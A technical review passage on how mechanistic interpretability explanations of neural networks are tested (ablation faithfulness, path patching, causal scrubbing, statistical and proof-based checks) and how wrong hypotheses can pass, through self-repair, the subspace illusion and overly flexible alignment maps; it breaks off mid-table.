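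An average can also hide large differences between prompts. On some IOI prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, presumably because the model's own difference was close to zero. Adding more parts to a circuit doesn't reliably fix a bad score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 and another with 0.07. Faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly as the researchers added more features.

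### Path patching

Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure one connection at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to test a whole hypothesis, stated as a list of the routes from input to output that matter. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. The network computes

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route, and the researcher can give every appearance its own copy:

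output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, the researcher sets x₃ to a contrast input and the other three copies to the original. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. The score for a hypothesis is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only the unimportant routes get the contrast input) / (average change when all routes get it)

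The changes are absolute values, so an increase on one prompt can't cancel a decrease on another.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to examine induction, the mechanism in the Aunt Sally example, in a two-layer model. According to the standard account, a first-layer head records which token came before each token, and a second-layer head uses that record to find the token to copy. That account explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed.

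The researchers then revised the hypothesis three times. They first allowed for first-layer heads that pass on information about the current token, which raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the model match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. They then looked at the words on which the hypothesis did worst, and suspected that one of the heads also repeats words that have already appeared, whatever came before them. Adding the routes for this raised the score to 73.5%. Adding routes tends to raise the score, and a hypothesis that includes every route gets 100% by definition, so the gain has to be weighed against the number of routes added.

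Path patching takes relatively little computation because each comparison needs only two inputs, and the researchers ran it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Passing the test shows that the listed routes are sufficient on the tested inputs but, like a high faithfulness score, doesn't show that the list is complete. Path patching also doesn't test what the parts on a route compute.

### Interchange interventions

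An interchange intervention tests what a part of the network represents. The researcher writes a small causal model with named variables and matches each variable to an activation in the network. If the explanation is right, changing a variable in the small model should have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activation in the network. This relation is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops its theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

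Consider a network that takes three digits and answers "true" if either of the first two is above 3. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first digit is above 3, activation B represents whether the second is, and activation D is true if either A or B is. The hypothesis also includes the claim that the third digit and another activation, C, don't affect the output.

On the input (1, 2, 7), A and B are both false and the answer is "false". On (8, 0, 4), A is true. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 7) but copies in A's activation from (8, 0, 4). The small model predicts the answer will change to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the small model's prediction.

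This score needs a baseline. If every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, swapping A should change the answer only 19% of the time, because the first digits of the two inputs must fall on different sides of the threshold (48%) and the second digit must not already make the answer true (40%). An activation with no influence on the output would therefore score 81%. Using only pairs for which the swap should change the answer avoids this.

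The score also depends on how much the researcher swaps at once. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of the remaining units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%.

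Each swap takes only two runs of the network, but someone first has to guess which activation corresponds to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong matches can miss a causal structure that exists. A high score also leaves the rest of the network untested. In the example, swapping A doesn't test whether C is irrelevant.

### Causal scrubbing

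Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test all the parts of a hypothesis together. It replaces every activation with one from a different input, as long as the hypothesis implies that the replacement makes no difference. For the network above, with the original input (5, 6, 7) and the answer "true", one round could go like this:

1. D should be true. Choose another input on which it is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
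2. On that input, A should be true and B false. Choose a separate input for each, such as (4, 1, 2) for A and (2, 3, 9) for B. C shouldn't matter, so take its activation from any input, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. A should use only the first digit. Keep the 4 and take the other two digits from a random input, so that A runs on (4, 0, 3). In the same way, B keeps its 3 and runs on (8, 3, 1).
4. Feed the three activations into D and check whether the network still answers "true".

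None of the original digits is left, so the answer stays the same only if these inputs are interchangeable for the network in the way the hypothesis implies. If A actually checked for digits above 4, it would be false on (4, 0, 3), D would receive two false values, and the network would output "false". The researcher repeats the procedure with many random choices and measures how much of the original performance remains.

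Redwood Research tested hypotheses this way on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis that specified which three heads matter and how two of them work recovered 88% of the model's performance. Specifying how the third head works instead recovered 84%, and specifying how all three work recovered 72%. More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more replacements, and one run of the full hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs. For induction, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% and a revised one recovered 86%, on text chosen because induction was likely to help.

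The procedure can require a lot of computation because it traces each route back to the input separately. If A and B both used the output of an earlier part, the procedure would have to compute that part once for A and once for B, because it picks their inputs independently. Each further layer multiplies the number of routes. In GPT-2 small, a route can pass through any of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, or 26¹² ≈ 10¹⁷ routes over 12 layers. A hypothesis that treated every part as important would need a separate calculation for each route. One with a few important parts needs far fewer calculations, since the procedure runs all the unimportant parts on random inputs.

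Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If commas appear in all the long sentences in a dataset and in none of the short ones, a comma detector will pass as a length detector. Causal scrubbing also can't test a replacement when no other input has the required property. It can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out parts working against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

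One of the method's developers later wrote of the early scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is roughly right but missing some details, or that it is too incomplete to be useful. This developer now thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and prefers to judge interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks. The negative results helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. Others still use the method on small models, and some of their explanations have held up well.

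| Test | Computation | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating everything outside the circuit | About two runs per prompt | What each part computes, and whether other parts can do the same job |
| Path patching | Two inputs per comparison | The same, but for routes |
| Interchange intervention | Two runs per swap | Any part without a matching variable |
| Causal scrubbing | Up to one calculation per route | Features that always occur together, and situations missing from the data |

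### Statistical tests of published circuits

None of these scores comes with a natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set one by using statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the researchers reject only if the data would be unlikely under it. They used a 5% significance level and three strict tests:

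- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** The researchers ablate the circuit and run what remains. The null hypothesis is that its scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's, as they should be if the circuit held everything relevant to the task.
- **Minimality.** The researchers add random routes to the circuit and measure the effect of removing edges from them. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that removing it has a larger effect than removing at least 90% of these random edges. If they can reject this for any edge, the circuit contains something unnecessary.

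A circuit passes when the researchers can't reject the null hypothesis. They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
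| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are correct by construction, so the fact that they passed suggests that the tests are reasonable. But failing to reject a null hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true. With too few prompts, even a bad circuit could pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen.

The equivalence test is also oddly strict, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit's failure on this test is therefore less damaging than it sounds. Its failure on minimality is more informative, because the researchers could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness. They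 could also remove about half the edges in the circuit that handles years with similarly little effect.

Looser tests compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size made from edges outside that circuit.

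Strangely, ablating the IOI or year circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

### Fresh data and repeated checks

A fair test of a circuit uses prompts that played no part in choosing it. Suppose a search compares 100 circuits that all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and that chance variation in the prompts adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each measured score. The best of the 100 will typically score about 0.88, but around 0.80 on new prompts. A search over thousands of edges creates many more opportunities for chance to inflate the score, and it can also select a circuit that relies on regularities peculiar to the search prompts, as happened with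 the pruned circuits in the pronoun task. New prompts made from the same templates can show that a score was inflated by chance, but detecting a dependence on the templates requires different kinds of prompt.

Researchers can test a circuit hypothesis on prompts they held back, but those prompts give an unbiased test only once. In practice, researchers check results as they come in, stop when the evidence looks strong, and go looking for failures. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance. If researchers recompute it after every 100 prompts and stop when the result looks favourable, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

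Asiaee's paper, published in July 2026, replaces the interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes. After n prompts, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

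The δₙ add up to 0.05 however long the test runs. After 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval when the sample size is fixed in advance.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, it starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against m as the scores arrive. It rules out every m whose stake reaches 20, because the stake for the true average has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so. On the IOI task, the margin after 2,000 prompts was about 0.005.

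The IOI test restored a circuit's activations in an altered prompt and measured how much of the original behaviour came back, with scores clipped to between 0 and 1. For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 prompts to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. The betting method needed only 110 prompts to establish the same recovery for a circuit of three heads. The statistics can establish that restoring these three heads recovers most of the behaviour, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

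The method also lets an analyst focus on likely failures without making the average misleading. If one kind of test makes up 1% of the intended mixture but 20% of the tests the analyst runs, each test of that kind gets a weight of 0.05. The analyst always draws some tests from the intended mixture to keep any weight from becoming too large. In Asiaee's experiments, this focus worked better for finding failures than for confirming a high score, and one confirmation took 131 tests instead of 64.

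The guarantee covers a single claim fixed in advance. An analyst who changes the hypothesis after seeing it fail, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with induction, has made a new claim. If there are 20 candidates, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% allowance equally, so that each gets 0.25%. An analyst who doesn't know how many revisions there will be could use a declining allowance, such as 3.0% for the first hypothesis, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Each revised hypothesis would also need fresh prompts, because the analyst used the results from the old ones to revise it.

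### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof about a model's performance covers every input, including rare failures that sampling can miss. Running the model on every input would provide such a proof, but this is impractical for GPT-2 small, which has more than 10⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 15 tokens. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model could make the proof shorter.

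"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, so most of its attention goes to the largest, which it copies to the output. The models also contain many small effects that this explanation leaves out, such as the influence of each number's position.

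Ablation tests replace the effects of the unexplained parts of the computation with an average or a sample, while a proof must assume that these effects take whatever values are worst for the model. If the explained part puts the right answer ahead by 5 logits and the unexplained parts can change that by at most 3, the model must be right. The researchers can apply this argument to whole groups of inputs at once. In one proof, they showed that the model is correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, so they only had to check those.

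| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checking sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Using more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. The third takes a further 16 times less computation, but its guarantee is another 25 points weaker. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found the same trade-off throughout. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplified version of the head's attention was closer to the real one.

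Short proofs gave weak guarantees because small unexplained effects add up. If ten random, independent effects each shift the result by 1 logit in either direction, they partly cancel and usually total around 3 logits. A proof that doesn't explain the cancellation has to allow for all ten shifting the result the same way, and the total of 10 logits would overturn a lead of 5. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. One proof strategy guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy for models that were almost always right.

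The guarantee concerns the model's accuracy, not whether the explanation is true. Running the model on every input gives the best guarantee but explains nothing, so a proof is evidence of understanding when it is short and its guarantee is strong. Larger models have more layers in which errors can build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why those errors cancel. They suggest making arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, but this would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

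### Searching for circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for a circuit by starting with the full network and removing one part at a time. They keep each removal only if a verification program can prove that the circuit still matches the network. The program analyzes a combined network that contains the original and the circuit side by side, and calculates how far apart their outputs could be.

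The proof can cover variation in both the input and the ablation. For the input, it can show that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's for every image in a continuous range around the examples. For the ablation, it can show that this holds for any values the parts outside the circuit could take on a given range of inputs, rather than only for zero or the mean. This addresses the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found, at least within the chosen range.

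The researchers tested the method on image classifiers, using neurons or image filters as the parts. For variation in the input, they compared it with the same search based on samples:

| Dataset | Time per circuit, sampled / proved | Parts, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 0.23 s / 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% |
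| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s / 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s / 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s / 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% |

Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere between the points where they were checked. The proved circuits all held over the whole range and were only slightly larger.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". The weakest, which Adolfi and colleagues introduced, requires the circuit to contain at least one part it needs. A stronger version requires the circuit to need every part, but the circuit may still be too big. Suppose three parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with exclusive-or, so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part gives wrong answers, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a circuit that works. A still stronger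 version requires that no group of parts can be removed, and the strongest requires that no smaller working circuit exists anywhere in the network.

If adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, removing parts one at a time is enough to check that the circuit contains no unnecessary groups of parts. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't have this property. In the IOI circuit, Shi and colleagues found that faithfulness went both up and down as they removed more edges. Hadad and colleagues prove that their guarantees have the property when the guarantees cover input and ablation together, under certain conditions on the ranges. They also have a slower method that calculates a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and some of the circuits they found were exactly that size.

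Current verification programs can't provide these guarantees for large language models because the networks are too big. The proofs may also be less useful for text than for images. A small change to every pixel gives another plausible image, but a small change to a token's vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so a proof over a continuous range around one prompt may cover few other sentences.

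## How a wrong hypothesis can pass the tests

An intervention meant to change only one thing in a model often changes how later parts behave too, and can even cause the model to reach the answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use. A false hypothesis can then score well and a true one badly, even when the researcher follows the test procedure correctly.

### Self-repair

The best-documented case is still the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the eight backup heads raised their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

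Ablating heads one at a time therefore understates the importance of both groups, because whichever group is still intact does the work.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds by itself to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer.

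In one study, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the output for most layers and prompts. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up about 70% of the resulting drop in the token's logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 to a token's logit would lower that logit by only 0.6.

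A direct effect larger than the total effect is a useful warning sign, and checking for it takes little computation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used this gap to measure self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly among heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A fixed correction therefore wouldn't give the head's true contribution.

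Like backups, late MLPs can reduce the measured effect of an ablation. McGrath and colleagues found some that lower the logit of the preferred token, and lower it less when the attention layer promoting that token is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report a similar pattern in runs with nothing ablated. In five of seven open model families, many layers partly undo what the previous layer has just written. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, whereas unrelated outputs would be close to 0. Interventions showed that the correction strengthens or weakens with the earlier layer's output. Ablating the earlier layer should therefore also remove some of the correction, so the measured effect would be smaller than what the layer wrote. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so experience with its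 circuits may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to ablation.

### Searching for parts that work together

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known group S:

score(u) = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present)

A dormant backup gets a high score, while an irrelevant head, or one that matters equally in both conditions, scores about zero. On the IOI task, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

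The high score might reflect a badly damaged model. To check, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed those sets instead, the score was 40%, slightly worse than chance. In another test, they removed the name movers while freezing the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so those heads couldn't compensate. The model lost a further 0.90 logits.

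The method's main limitation is that the analyst must already know the main group. The evidence from other mechanisms is also weaker. The score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

A better method of scoring each part separately won't solve the problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard patching score for one part also includes interactions, which depend on the state of other parts. In the IOI circuit, these interactions hide some important parts and inflate the scores of others. The ablation effects that cancelled out, making pruned circuits look faithful, also depend on how parts combine.

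*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) presents a search method that accounts for interactions without needing to know the main circuit. It starts from a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to have made no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In a network, the equivalent is to hold later heads at their normal activations so that they can't compensate. With the usual patching score, the backup name movers scored higher than the main ones, 0.74 to 0.14. Averaging over runs that held different later heads fixed reversed the order, with the main ones at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60.

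The search program JuntaLearner gives every head an adjustable score. At each step it draws several groups of heads, favouring high-scoring heads, and patches each group. It then adjusts the scores to favour the groups whose patching did the most damage. The groups start large, so that a head and its backup can fall in the same group, and then shrink to distinguish individual heads. In GPT-2 small, they shrink from 20 heads to one.

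The researchers compared methods on five tasks in each of three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured the damage from removing the circuit as a share of the damage from removing every head. To measure specificity, they subtracted the average damage that removing the circuit did to the model's other tasks. The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes, with more weight on small ones, and the best possible score is 1.

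| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, a learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates, but on these averages it is barely better than patching every head exactly. Settings tuned to each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but the researchers used the same scores to choose those settings. Its practical advantage is speed on larger models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

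Surprisingly, holding later heads fixed generally didn't help the search. It lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and improved only specificity in Qwen3-1.7B. Starting with large groups and shrinking them helped in all three models. Patching a head and its backup together may already show most of what holding the backup fixed would.

A poor circuit can also pass a removal test if it includes general-purpose heads, because removing them damages almost any behaviour. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal in four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative in three, and it kept ranking the same heads highest for different tasks. An analyst who sees a large drop after removing a circuit should therefore check whether unrelated tasks suffer as well.

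### Activations that no input produces

A model can seem to repair itself even when no later head or MLP responds. The final normalisation step amplifies whatever an ablation leaves, as it did in the pruned circuits. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size, and removing a head usually makes that number smaller. For a head whose output goes straight to this final step, Rushing and Nanda give the change in the right token's logit as

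Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head adds 0.2 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is about −0.20, so the logit rises by about 0.10. The head was helping, but the ablation makes it look harmful.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair. How often it happens depends on the value that replaces the head's output. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head had been contributing positively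 to it.

An ablation can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works, because training never adjusted the later layers for it. Resampling gives each part a realistic value, but the combination can still be impossible. For example, one head may have an activation from a French sentence while the heads around it have activations from an English one. The risk grows with the number of replacements, so it is especially high in causal scrubbing.

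An analyst can check for this by comparing the size of the residual stream after an ablation with its range in ordinary runs, and by repeating the test with a different replacement. A conclusion that holds only under zero ablation is doubtful. The analyst can also fix the divisor at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did so, their method's success at ranking backups rose from 94% to 98%, which suggests that rescaling had been adding noise. But a stream with the wrong divisor is also a state the model would never reach, and fixing the divisor does not correct unusual responses in other layers.

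### The subspace illusion

Since features seem to be directions in activation space, researchers often patch one direction instead of a whole head or layer. Let a be the activation on the original input, b the activation on the other input, and v a direction of length 1. The patch changes a only along v:

patched = a + ((b − a) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer in the expected way through a pathway that the model doesn't use. Their toy network has three hidden units and simply copies its input x:

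hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit matters in ordinary use. The first varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which involves only the first two units, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

a = (1, 0, 1) and b = (5, 0, 5)

(b − a) · v = 4/√2

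patched = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5, as it would if v carried the value of x. In fact, the first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which is dormant on every real input. Patching either unit alone has no effect.

This can happen in many ways in transformer MLPs. They have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neuron activity don't affect their output. If one of these patterns varies with the feature of interest, combining it with a dormant direction gives a patch that appears to work. A search for the direction that best changes the answer can easily find such a combination.

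Makelov and colleagues found an example in the IOI task. A single direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers seemed to encode the order of the two names, although that layer contributes very little to the circuit. They argue that the same mechanism explains an earlier finding that a small change to a layer's weights could make a language model give a new answer about, say, the location of the Eiffel Tower, whether or not those weights had stored the old fact. Such an edit does roughly the same thing as patching one direction, so it too can work through a dormant pathway.

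A direction is suspicious if patching it has more effect than patching the whole component that contains it. In the toy network, patching the first two units in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues also split a suspicious direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they can use, then patch only along the usable part. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion.

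*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this second test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries x, so (0, 0, 1) is a genuine direction. The part of it that the output can use is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along only that part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the full effect. The same calculation for v gives 2.6, or 40%, so the illusory direction does better than the genuine one. Rescaling the shortened directions to length 1 doesn't help the test tell them apart, since both then give 5.

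Wu and colleagues conclude that "illusion" is the wrong word for these effects, which they attribute to how networks spread information over many units. There is no reason to expect real inputs to produce activations only in directions that later layers use. They also think the IOI evidence is weak, because the patches in MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, whereas such patches succeeded around 85% of the time in their own work on another model. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

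The objection to the second test is convincing, but it doesn't make v a correct account of how the toy network normally works. The patch sets the second unit to 2, a value that no input gives it. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's output. But an auditor who tried to disable the behaviour by ablating the first two units would find that the network still copied its input perfectly.

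Makelov and colleagues recommend asking for more evidence than a change in the model's answer. They ran further experiments to confirm the role in the model's computation of a residual stream direction that also encodes the order of the names. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than directions inside MLPs. But they could check the residual stream direction only because earlier work had mapped the circuit by hand, and an auditor looking at a new behaviour has no such map.

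### Maps that do the work themselves

An interchange intervention needs a rule, called an alignment map, that locates each variable of the hypothesis in the network. The map might pick out one neuron or one direction, but the definition of causal abstraction permits far more complicated functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that gives the same answers.

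The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network solves the task. Every layer must also keep different inputs distinguishable, have room to represent the algorithm's variables, and be able to produce any possible output under some setting of its activations. These conditions are fairly mild for a large network.

To see why the result holds, suppose a network has memorised the sums of all pairs of single digits. The hypothesis is that it adds them by the schoolbook method and represents whether there is a one to carry. Each pair of digits produces a different activation, so a complex enough map can identify the activation for 7 and 5, compute that their sum is over 9, and output a carry. When the researcher swaps in a different value for the carry, the map can produce an activation that makes the remaining layers give the answer the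 hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis passes the test even though the map is doing the arithmetic that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that a wrong hypothesis can pass in practice, using language models with random weights, which can't do the IOI task. With flexible enough maps, interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100%. A high score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless the same kind of map does much worse on an untrained one. A score is also suspect if it keeps rising as the map gets more complex.

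One remedy is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. This assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and a correct hypothesis will fail if it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to trade off the maps' complexity against their accuracy. Linear maps can also let a wrong hypothesis pass, because the subspace illusion can arise from a single direction. Researchers can at least choose the type of map before seeing the results and report how simpler ones perform.

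### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

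The proposed control is to repeat the whole analysis on networks that have the same architecture but random weights. If the researcher uses B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 networks can give a significant result at the usual 5% level.

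The paper tests the idea on probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. One set of probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of it. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

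A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model clearly beat this control, so the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with chance would suggest. In all three experiments, the warning sign was that the result looked much less impressive compared with a random network than with chance.

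Randomising all the weights tests only whether training matters. The paper suggests other controls for narrower questions, such as randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels, or using a copy of the model from partway through training. Several need at most one extra run per input, so they are practical for large models. The paper also recommends that researchers report the uncertainty in their explanations and state which alternatives they haven't ruled out.

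The main control is harder to apply to circuits. A random network usually can't perform the behaviour, so its score is about the same whether its parts are intact or ablated. Faithfulness divides by the difference between those two scores, so the result is meaningless when the difference is close to zero. An alternative is to give the trained model a task it never learned. The nonsense pronoun task was a control of this kind, and the pruning procedure failed it. Even a circuit that passes such controls may be only one of several that explain the behaviour equally well.

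## When several different circuits fit the same behaviour

Suppose a network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs A OR B. A researcher scores three possible circuits by setting everything outside each one to 0. Keeping only A gives A OR 0, and keeping only B gives 0 OR B, both of which equal X. Keeping both changes nothing. So {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful.

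Requiring minimality still leaves two circuits, {A} and {B}, which have no parts in common. It also rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, because either part can be removed without losing the behaviour.

Changing one part at a time in the intact network does settle it, because each circuit implies a different set of outputs:

| Change to the intact network | Actual output | {A} implies | {B} implies | {A, B} implies |
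|---|---|---|---|---|
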